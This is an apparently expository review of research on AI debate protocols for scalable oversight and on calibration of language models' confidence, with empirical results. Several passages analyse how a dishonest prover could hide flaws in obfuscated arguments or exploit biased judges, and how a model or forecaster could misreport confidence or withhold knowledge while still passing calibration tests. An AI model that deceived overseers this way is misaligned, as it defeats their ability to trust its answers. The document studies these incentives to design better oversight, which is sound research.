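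*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate in general assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this assumption may be unrealistic. It proposes methods in which a single AI system proves its answer to a weaker verifier. Prover-estimator debate doesn't assume that either model is truthful, since it is designed to reward truthful answers, but the objection about equal ability applies to it.

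### Stable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of every subclaim is within e of its correct value of 0 or 1, the probability of the claim they support is within ρe of its correct value. The example with ten pieces of evidence has ρ = 2, because the claim fails only if at least five pieces fail. A proof that needs all ten of its steps to be right has ρ = 10. Even when the proof is correct, the estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one step being wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. It then assigns probability 0 to the proof being valid, although its probability for each step is only 10 points too low.

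If the protocol uses ρ = 2 for arguments of this second kind, the estimator gains by lying. In the earlier debate, the estimator assigns a true answer a probability of 20%. If all ten subclaims are needed at each level, the error shrinks from 80 points to 8 and then to 0.8, so the estimator loses only 0.008 on the human verdict. An honest prover who presents a correct but fragile proof ends up with 0.033 in total, compared with 0.125 if the estimator is truthful.

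A larger ρ fixes this but makes the rewards much smaller. No rule with q subclaims can have ρ above q, so setting ρ = q covers every argument. With ten subclaims and six rounds of splitting, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff then falls from 1/128 to 1/10,000,000. A challenger who chose subclaims at random would find a single flaw in one debate in a million, so without stability the protocol would have no advantage over random search.

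Even for stable arguments, the guaranteed size of the estimator is enormous. With ρ = 2, six rounds of ten subclaims, questions of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 10²¹ gates, ignoring constants, for an argument with only a million claims at the bottom. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. That is fair in that the extra computation doesn't grow with the difficulty of the subclaims, but at sizes like these, checking every claim would take less computation. The figure is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far fewer gates.

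The corrected definition of stability concerns each subclaim's overall probability. The original definition limited errors in each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier ones, which doesn't cover an estimator whose errors occur together. For example, such an estimator could give ten true subclaims a 10% chance of all being false and a 90% chance of all being true. Each subclaim's overall probability is off by only 10 points, but if the first is false, the others are certain to be false.

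Brown-Cohen and Irving propose to obtain stable arguments from independent evidence, using a construction that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The argument relies on a majority vote over several human judgements instead of a single one. Suppose each of ten pieces of evidence has a 5% chance of misleading the judge. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more mislead at once is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten come from one flawed source, the chance is still 5%. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time will see a 5% error rate in both cases.

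The protocol can't check for independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge would need other knowledge about how the evidence arose. If an argument is merely unstable, the protocol rejects it, which errs on the side of caution. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous, because the debate then determines which answer most of the evidence supports, and this may differ from the answer to the original question.

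### The disagreement with Barnes

Barnes replied to the forum post that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why, since the paper showed that a dishonest prover can't win by obfuscating. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original question was how to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones.

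Barnes's point about what remains unsolved seems right to me, but the soundness result does more than let the protocol reject long arguments. It lets the protocol accept a long argument if it is stable, without anyone having to find a flaw in an unstable one.

Barnes also called the stability condition strong, because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The 2025 definition required errors to shrink at each level. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave an example in which subclaims believed with 90% probability should support the main claim with 95% probability. The 2026 definition allows errors to grow by a factor ρ, so it excludes fewer arguments, but an honest prover still gets almost no reward for long proofs in which every step matters.

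She would prefer a protocol that accounts for how the debaters understand the argument. A mathematician who knows the theory behind a primality test can quickly check any lemma in its proof, and would probably find a flaw if there were one. Nobody has a similarly quick way to find the range that contains a factor. A protocol that accounted for this difference could accept the proof, however fragile its structure, and reject the list of ranges. Irving agreed with her and said his team hoped to run more experiments with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscation.

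No one knows how often people can find stable arguments for real questions. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if human judges are systematically biased, for example if they tend to find positive claims probable. The prover could then write subclaims that exploit the bias, and the estimator would lose reward either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. Debate is a shortcut for evaluating a very large tree of human judgements, and if the full evaluation would give a wrong answer, even a perfect shortcut would give the same wrong answer.

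### From the proof to training

The procedure that constructs the estimator can't be used for training, because each correction compares the estimator's probabilities with the correct answers to the subclaims. In the RSA example, those answers include which range contains the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run". They use it to prove that a suitable estimator of limited size exists. In an actual debate, the estimator would have to learn from the rewards alone, and the proof doesn't show that it would succeed.

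A developer can judge the success of training from the prover's average payoff only if they have separate reason to believe that the estimator is close to its best response. A prover that often answers wrongly can't earn close to 1/ρ^(d+1) against a good enough estimator, but a badly trained estimator would let a dishonest prover earn a high payoff.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first attempt to train language models end to end in this protocol. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of several thousand words and multiple-choice questions. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both players began as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 billion or 8 billion in two others. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0,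 replaced the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each final claim.

Training followed the prover-first order and ran for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, the models held three debates per question, and the estimator learned from the judge's labels by minimising the Brier score. Every fifth iteration, reinforcement learning updated the prover, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

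Neither player clearly improved. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated but did not fall steadily. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. With the larger models, the prover's reward stayed near zero and the estimator's score was just as noisy, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage.

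Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure is structural rather than a result of small scale. They attribute it to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but a prover that barely changes during training hasn't responded to any incentives, and models this small may be unable to split a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou also list model size, shallow debates and noisy labels among the likely causes. The estimator had an easier task than the protocol would give it, because it learned from labels for individual subclaims, which wouldn't be available for questions beyond human judgement. It still failed to improve, which suggests that estimating such probabilities was itself too hard for these models.

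The experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge's labels reliable, then training the estimator separately on well-formed subclaims until its calibration improves, and only then letting the two players adapt to each other. They would introduce deep arguments with hidden flaws only after that training is stable.

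## Which training objectives would produce such predictors?

Minimising a proper loss, such as squared error or log loss, produces a predictor that passes a class of tests if training gets close enough to the lowest loss that kind of model can reach. A developer could instead train the model against an adversary that searches for failed tests, reward it for low calibration error, or reward it only for correct answers. None of these alternatives works well alone, because adversarial training may never converge, a calibration reward can favour false reports, and a reward for correct answers does not depend on the stated confidence.

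### When no test can lower the loss

The update algorithm adds the output of a failed test to the predictor, which lowers its squared error. So if no such addition would lower the squared error, the predictor must already pass every test. Let c(x) be a test's weight on case x, between −1 and 1, and let β be its bias, E[c(x)(y − p(x))]. By the calculation that shows why the update algorithm stops, adding β·c(x) to every prediction lowers the squared error by at least β². For example, if a test has a bias of 0.05, this addition lowers the squared error by at least 0.0025. So if adding one test's output can't lower the squared error by more than ε², every test in the class has a bias of at most ε. Training can reach this point without anyone finding the tests, and the predictions there may still be far from the true probabilities.

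Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, apply this idea to tests that use only the prediction. They show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its predictions would lower a strictly proper loss (one that only the honest report minimises). The exaggerator fails this condition because relabelling its 100% as 90% and its 40% as 50% lowers its squared error from 0.18 to 0.17. They also prove that if the best relabelling that changes gradually with the prediction would lower the squared error by G, then the calibration error, measured with weights that also change gradually, is between G/2 and √G.

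A model can minimise a proper loss within its class and still be miscalibrated if the class is too narrow to include a recalibrated version of it. The user guide for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it minimises log loss directly. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single measurement x. The outcome is always no when x is below −1, always yes when x is above 1, and equally likely to be yes or no in between. Logistic regression fits a single S-shaped curve, and the best one rises from about 20% to about 80% across the middle range, where the true probability is always 50%. A predictor that always gave 50% would be calibrated here but would have a higher log loss.

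### Large networks and what they assume

Neural networks are less restricted, because a larger network can contain a smaller one together with a correction. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider every test that a network with k nodes can compute. If a predictor with n nodes fails such a test, adding the test as a correction gives a network with n + k + 2 nodes and a lower loss.

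That doesn't yet contradict the predictor being the best of its own size. We still need to show that k + 2 extra nodes rarely help much. The lowest achievable squared error never rises with size and lies between 0 and 1, so there are at most (k + 2)/α sizes at which adding k + 2 nodes lowers it by more than α. At every other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the minimum has a bias of at most √(α + ε) on every test. For tests with 1,000 nodes and a tolerance of 0.05, α = 0.002 and ε = 0.0005 are small enough. The guarantee may then fail at no more than 501,000 sizes, or about 5% of the sizes up to ten million.

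Unlucky sizes exist, at least for simpler predictors. Suppose the outcome is the majority result of many coin tosses, and the predictor can use all but k of them. A test that takes the majority of the remaining k tosses correlates with the outcome but not with the prediction, so every predictor of that size fails it if k is a large enough share of the total. Błasiok and colleagues avoid unlucky sizes by adding a small penalty for each node and choosing the size during training.

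The theorem applies to networks whose loss, measured on the whole population rather than on a sample, is within ε of the lowest that any network of that size achieves. It doesn't establish whether training produces such a network. In particular, it doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which changes the network's parameters in small steps that each lower the loss on a few examples. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training will produce fairness without any effort to ensure it.

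Their paper on proper losses gives two informal reasons for optimism. People who build leading networks would have added another layer if that noticeably lowered the loss, and an extra layer or two is enough to carry out a gradual relabelling. SGD might also find such a simple improvement by itself before training ends, though the paper calls this conjecture "informal and speculative". Both reasons are more convincing for relabelling, which only needs a function of one number, than for a test that has to recognise some unusual group of cases.

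The loss must also be low on new cases. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so a low training loss did not mean a low loss on new images, and the classifiers were poorly calibrated. Most large language models are trained on each text only once, so their training loss is a good estimate of their loss on new text.

### Predicting the next token

Language models learn by assigning probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and minimising the log loss on the token that follows. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that minimising this loss can make whole passages pass tests, even though training scores only one token at a time.

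Their tests, which they call distinguishers, read a document up to some point, plus the next k tokens, and output 0 or 1. A distinguisher might check whether every bracket closes or whether a step of arithmetic is right. Its advantage is averaged over all positions in the text. The distinguishers are recurrent neural networks with a limited number of nodes and limited running time, which read one token at a time and keep a working memory.

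If a distinguisher flags 12% of the model's ten-token passages for unclosed brackets but only 2% of real passages, its advantage is α = 0.1, and a better model is easy to describe.

1. Multiply the probability of every flagged passage by e^(−0.1), which is about 0.905.
2. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the rates are the same after every opening text, the share of flagged passages falls from 12% to about 11%.
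3. Convert the result back into next-token probabilities by adding up the passages that begin with each token.

Ten-token windows overlap, so the correction can't apply to all of them at once. Cao and Vempala apply it to every tenth starting position and choose the best of the ten offsets. They prove that the average loss per token falls by at least α²/4k, which is 0.00025 here. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 10.8, so there can be at most about 43,000 corrections of this size.

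As with squared error, the model can be trained without knowing the distinguisher. The procedure trains one model, then a slightly larger one, and keeps the smaller if the loss improved by less than ε²/4k. Otherwise it tries the next size. If the starting size is chosen at random from a wide enough range, training two models is enough with probability at least 90%.

A simple way to correct the model is to build the new one from two copies of the old one, but this doubles the size with every correction. Cao and Vempala copy only the working memory, so the size grows with the square of the number of corrections. For distinguishers with up to ℓ nodes, the final model needs about k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, regardless of document length. With k = 10, ℓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about a billion nodes, ignoring constants.

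The bound on running time is far worse. Each correction goes through every possible passage of k tokens and repeats the work of all the earlier corrections. With the same numbers and an alphabet of only two symbols, the bound is around 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps. Cao and Vempala think that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In their example, which resembles the factoring exam for forecasters, a small distinguisher can check a list of prime factors, but a model must factor the number to write the list. The theorem explains why minimising next-token loss pushes a model towards coherent passages, but at these values it gives no guarantee for a model that anyone could run.

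The distinguishers compare the model with its training text, which may be false. If 30% of the passages that answer some medical question repeat a myth, a test for the myth accepts 30% of real passages, and the model has to repeat the myth about as often to pass. Likewise, when the model writes "there is a 70% chance", the tests compare this with how often people write such a sentence in that context, rather than with how often the event happens. A model can have excellent probabilities for the next token and still write poor probabilities in its answers. To improve the written probabilities, a developer has to score them against outcomes.

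### Training against an adversary

A second model can search for tests that the predictor fails, and the predictor can learn to defeat it. In this form of training, the predictor tries to make the following quantity small, where the maximum is over the tests the adversary can compute:

max over c of | E[c(x)(y − p(x))] |

Generative adversarial networks use the same approach for images. One network produces them, and a discriminator network learns to separate them from real ones.

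If the predictor corrects each failed test exactly, as the update algorithm does, the game ends after at most 1/(4ε²) rounds. But the two models usually change at the same time in small steps, and that guarantee no longer applies. A very small example shows what can go wrong. Half of the cases in a group turn out yes, the predictor gives them all the probability p, and the adversary gives them a weight w. The adversary's payoff is w(0.5 − p). Let e be the error p − 0.5 and η the step size. If both players follow their gradients, e becomes e + ηw and w becomes w − ηe, so that

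(e + ηw)² + (w − ηe)² = (1 + η²)(e² + w²)

The two players circle the solution and drift slowly away from it. With steps of 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 140 rounds until p and w reach their limits. If the steps are small, the average prediction over many rounds still ends up close to 0.5, which is also why the betting algorithm for sequential forecasts works. But averaging doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their predictions. Training on squared error alone would move p straight to 0.5.

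The result also depends on how strong the adversary is. When a weak adversary stops finding failures, the predictor may still fail tests the adversary couldn't compute. A strong adversary can find failures that the human checker would have missed. In the two-group example, the system reports 0.5 for every medical claim although it can tell the two halves apart. If the adversary is a copy of that system, it can also sort the claims, so it can find the test that exposes the omission. The checker then only has to supply outcomes and confirm the failure on fresh claims.

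An adversary is most useful for rare groups. If predictions are off by 0.3 in a group that makes up 0.1% of cases, correcting them lowers the overall squared error by only 0.00009. Training that stops within 0.0001 of the minimum could leave the error in place, but an adversary rewarded for finding large errors within a group would look for it. Błasiok and colleagues point out that this search is compatible with minimising a loss, since correcting the predictions for any group it finds would also lower the loss. This suggests using the adversary to find the errors and a proper loss to correct them, which avoids the circling.

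### Rewarding low calibration error

A developer who wants calibrated reports might reward low calibration error directly, but this can reward lying. Suppose a forecaster makes one prediction a day for two days. Day 1's outcome is a fair coin flip, and day 2's is certain to be no. The total calibration error is the ECE multiplied by the number of days. An honest forecaster says 0.5 on day 1 and 0 on day 2, for a total error of 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. But if day 1 turns out yes, the forecaster can say 0.5 again on day 2. Half the days with a 0.5 forecast are then yes, so the total error is zero. By lying only in this case, the forecaster lowers the expected error from 0.5 to 0.25.

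Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, began the systematic study of whether calibration measures reward honest forecasts. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises its expected value by reporting them. In their example, days come in blocks of three. A coin toss decides the first day's outcome, the second day's is certain to be no, and the third day's is certain to be yes. Whichever way the coin lands, a forecaster can cancel the resulting error by misreporting on one of the next two days, and so achieve perfect calibration every time. Over 300 days, an honest forecaster has a total error of about 4 on average, because of chance variation in the coin tosses.

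Haghtalab and colleagues show that the problem also arises whenever outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's calibration error, measured with gradual weights, then grows like √T over T days, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T.

Proper losses are truthful but don't measure calibration. A forecaster who says 50% for every fair coin toss is perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25 on each toss. Haghtalab and colleagues want a truthful measure that is also complete and sound, meaning that the average error tends to zero for correct forecasts but not for systematically wrong ones. Their subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE) includes each day with probability 1/2, computes the calibration error on the included days using weights that change gradually with the forecast, and averages over all possible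 selections. A lie on day 2 then helps in selections that include day 1 but hurts in selections that leave it out. Honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the lowest achievable SSCE.

Combining truthful penalties doesn't always give a truthful measure. U-calibration takes the worst case over all proper losses, and *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that honesty is optimal for each loss separately but can stop being optimal for the worst case. The same paper shows that a low SSCE doesn't limit how much listeners could lose by trusting the forecasts.

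### Truthful measures for a batch

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the forecaster has to make every prediction before seeing any outcome, but most measures aren't, even in this setting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the cases' true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster uses a different number for every case, so ECE compares each forecast with a single yes or no, and the error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero.

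Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and sorts the T cases into those with forecasts below it and those with forecasts at or above it. In each bin it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the sum. ATB is the total for the two bins divided by T², averaged over all thresholds. If outcomes are independent, then

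expected ATB = ATB with p\* in place of the outcomes + (1/T²) Σ p\*(x)(1 − p\*(x))

The first term is zero for honest forecasts. The second doesn't depend on the forecasts, because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, however one divides them into bins. The usual binned error also divides by the size of each bin, which rewards a forecaster for putting many cases in one bin.

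The table returns to the two-day example, after day 1 has turned out yes.

| Penalty | Honest (0.5, then 0) | Dishonest (0.5 twice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total calibration error | 0.5 | 0 |
| SSCE | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ATB | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The lie still helps under ATB because the forecaster has already seen an outcome. If the forecaster had to make both forecasts before day 1, the honest pair would have an expected ATB of 0.0625 and the dishonest pair 0.125.

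Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. Their simplest argument covers measures that ignore the order of the days. It uses n fair coin tosses followed by n days that are certain to be a yes. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, every toss comes up no. An honest forecaster's record then shows n noes at 50%, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% on the certain days, the record has as many yeses as noes. Once n is large enough, any measure that can tell good records from bad ones gives the dishonest record the better score. A longer proof covers measures that depend on the order.

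In this argument, a forecaster is tempted to misreport only on very rare sequences, so a measure can come extremely close to truthfulness. Gokul and colleagues start with an ordinary calibration measure, ignore errors small enough to be due to chance, and add a small multiple of squared error. For measures that satisfy a mild condition, honest forecasting is then optimal up to a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows. The squared-error term sets a minimum penalty that no strategy can avoid, and an honest forecaster's penalty exceeds that minimum by only a tiny fraction.

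Truthful measures are also better for comparing models. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier, measuring calibration error with 5 bins and then with 2,000. Changing the number of bins reversed the relation between calibration and predictive quality under the usual confidence-based error, but left it unchanged under the truthful errors.

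### Rewarding correct answers alone

Suppose a language model outputs an answer and a confidence c, and training gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns probability q to its answer being correct, its expected reward is q whatever c is. Training therefore favours the answer most likely to be correct, but always outputting a confidence of 99% gets the same expected reward as outputting q. Admitting ignorance instead of answering gets 0, so it never gets a higher reward than guessing.

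Subtracting a squared error gives the confidence a role. Let z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be z − (c − z)². Its expected value is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)²

The expected reward is highest at c = q, where it equals q². Since q² rises with q, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average with a confidence of 60%, but about 0.21 with a confidence of 99%.

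The reward for correctness has to stay because, if training used only the squared error, a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Lu and colleagues study the same problem for classifiers, whose confidence is the probability of their top-ranked class. They show that measuring confidence alone can reward a classifier for ranking the wrong class first, and that adding the error rate makes the measure truthful. For a single question, their measure is (c − z)² + (1 − z), which is 1 minus the reward above.

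The weight on the penalty also matters. If the squared error has weight λ, the expected reward for an honest report is q − λq(1 − q), which rises with q over the whole range only if λ is at most 1. With λ = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model would do better with the absurd answer, which earns 0. Log loss is worse because even a very small weight leaves some range of q where the absurd answer earns more. At equal weight, that range extends up to about q = 0.65. A bounded penalty such as squared error is therefore safer when the model chooses both the answer and the confidence.

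### What a proper loss adds to the tests

A system can pass the tests while withholding what it knows about the medical claims in group S, but a proper loss rewards disclosure. Suppose the system can tell that half of the claims are each true with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4. If it reports 0.5 for every claim, its expected squared error in S is 0.25. If it reports 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the error falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference of 0.01 is the average squared gap between the 0.5 report and the more informative ones. The trainer needs the outcomes but doesn't need to know which claims belong in which half.

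Truthful calibration measures reward this disclosure much less. For T claims drawn at random from S, the expected ATB is 0.25/T if the system always predicts 0.5 and 0.24/T if it predicts 0.6 or 0.4. With 1,000 claims, disclosure lowers the expected ATB by only 0.00001. ATB was designed to approach zero for every calibrated predictor, including one that reveals almost nothing.

Even under squared error, the reward for disclosure is small compared with the noise in the outcomes. On a single claim, changing the report from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the squared error by 0.09 if the claim is true and raises it by 0.11 if it is false. The average reduction of 0.01 reaches three standard errors only after roughly 900 such claims. If sorting the claims also takes a long computation, and training penalizes computing time, a reduction of 0.01 may not outweigh the penalty.

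## How well do trained models pass such tests?

Trained models pass many coarse calibration tests and fail some finer ones. Language models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but further training tends to make them overconfident. Corrections fitted to labelled examples remove much of the error within the groups they cover. These experiments usually test no more than a few dozen groups, whereas an overseer with modest computing power could search tens of millions of rules that combine four attributes.

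### Languages, topics and reasoning

Language is an obvious way to group the questions people ask an AI system. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (November 2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. In English, confidence exceeded accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points. Across 325 comparisons, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

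A small average gap can still matter to someone who accepts only confident answers. With a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English, the user can accept 85% of English answers. Getting 95% accuracy in the other languages requires a higher threshold, so the user can accept only 73% of answers on average, and 60% in Tamil. Finding the new threshold takes labelled questions in each language. With 50 of them, accuracy on new questions reached 93.7%, and with 500 it reached 94.9%.

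The same 500 questions can be used for temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all confidences in a language by a single factor. This lowered the ECE within languages from 4.1% to 2.9%. It can't make the confidences within a language better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it doesn't change the order of those confidences. The test class here has one group per language. An overseer could easily test finer groups, for example by splitting each language by subject.

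Topics are another natural choice of groups. Detommaso and colleagues (2024) introduced multicalibration for language models' confidence scores in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They sorted prompts into groups and corrected an existing confidence score wherever it was miscalibrated within a group, without changing the language model. They report that this substantially improved the scores' accuracy and calibration.

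Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on how the model reasoned. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answered questions from four benchmarks after writing out its reasoning. In a separate query, the same model judged whether each answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" became the initial score. An automatic procedure sorted the questions into 27 to 42 overlapping topics per benchmark. A language model then read each reasoning trace and answered a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

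The table gives the squared error on questions not used to make the corrections. The second row is a(1 − a), the error from stating a for every answer when the model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly.

| Confidence score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Average accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
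| Calibrated overall | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibrated on topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Multicalibrated on reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Multicalibrated on both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The initial scores, read as probabilities, had a much higher error than a constant prediction would have had. Overall calibration brought the error below the constant's, but only slightly below it on the two MMLU benchmarks. Most of the improvement there came from the groups, especially the ones based on reasoning.

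Correcting the scores for topic wasn't enough. After that correction, 87 answers about computer security had scores between 70% and 80%. Their average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of them were correct, so the group looked well calibrated. But only half of the 34 answers whose reasoning included several plausible options were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The scores were too high for the 34 and too low for the rest, and these errors cancelled in the average, as they did for the assistant that judged medical and legal claims.

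Correcting for reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics on all four benchmarks, although that correction never used the topics. In all six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues display, scores above 90% were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't. They also give an example in which adding a group makes the final predictor less accurate because an early correction merges cases, as in the cell-by-cell repair of the medical claims.

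A reasoning trace gives the checker information that is missing from the question and answer, much as a neural network's internal values do for a loss predictor. The trace can help even if it doesn't faithfully describe the computation, as long as its features correlate with errors. The experiment never used the corrected scores to train the model, so the model had no incentive to disguise its reasoning. Training that rewarded a high score might remove the correlation between trace features and errors.

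The data allowed far more tests than were run. By the bound used earlier for 60 million rules, the 4,126 MMLU questions held back for evaluation would be enough to check about 4.5 million tests at once to within 0.05. That tolerance is too loose for a group as small as one topic, but it would reveal errors spread over a large share of the answers.

### Stated confidence on different kinds of questions

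Users of a commercial model usually see only the confidence it states in words or numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose among four options and give the probability that the choice was correct. The 200 private questions were equally divided between spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known texts, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

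Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected squared error of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an error of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models had errors above 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an error of 0.367. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

These figures mix accuracy with calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it an error of about 0.143. Its actual error was lower because its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared average confidence with accuracy for each of four types of question, and found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all of them. Each type had only 50 questions, so chance could shift a measured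 accuracy by several points.

The same model can be badly calibrated on other questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists results that Scale AI, one of the benchmark's organisers, published in February 2026. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, calculates a root-mean-square calibration error from each model's stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 46% and an accuracy of 34%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 50% and 46%, and GPT-5 Pro had 49% and 32%. An average calibration score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions. A checker who can recognise expert-level questions should treat them as a separate group.

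Wrong answer keys also distort these measurements. According to the same article, a FutureHouse investigation suggested that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the listed answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with justified confidence looks overconfident.

### Before and after post-training

A language model's confidence can be measured from its sampled answers as well as from the confidence it states. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

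More than 650 evaluations covered two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation where they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference. Models further trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

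In a comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. The first two were trained with log loss, which is a proper loss. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour the responses people prefer, and its objective isn't a proper loss. The result fits the argument that minimising a proper loss removes simple errors in confidence, though three versions of one model are limited evidence.

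Step-by-step reasoning also broke the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was too low to reflect this. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration would fail here. Their theory requires a model to be able to tell which answers it is likely to give before it writes the first word, and it usually can't when the calculation is long. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers directly from the question. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated.

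All of these tests use only the model's confidence and don't check groups of questions within a dataset. An overseer could add millions of rules about the questions, and the base models' good results don't show how well they would do on those. Sampling 50 answers also takes much more compute than asking for one number, and the sampled confidence may differ from the number a model would state.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found a failure on a single group, text in Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning raised the model's confidence in Yoruba without changing its accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced this overconfidence.

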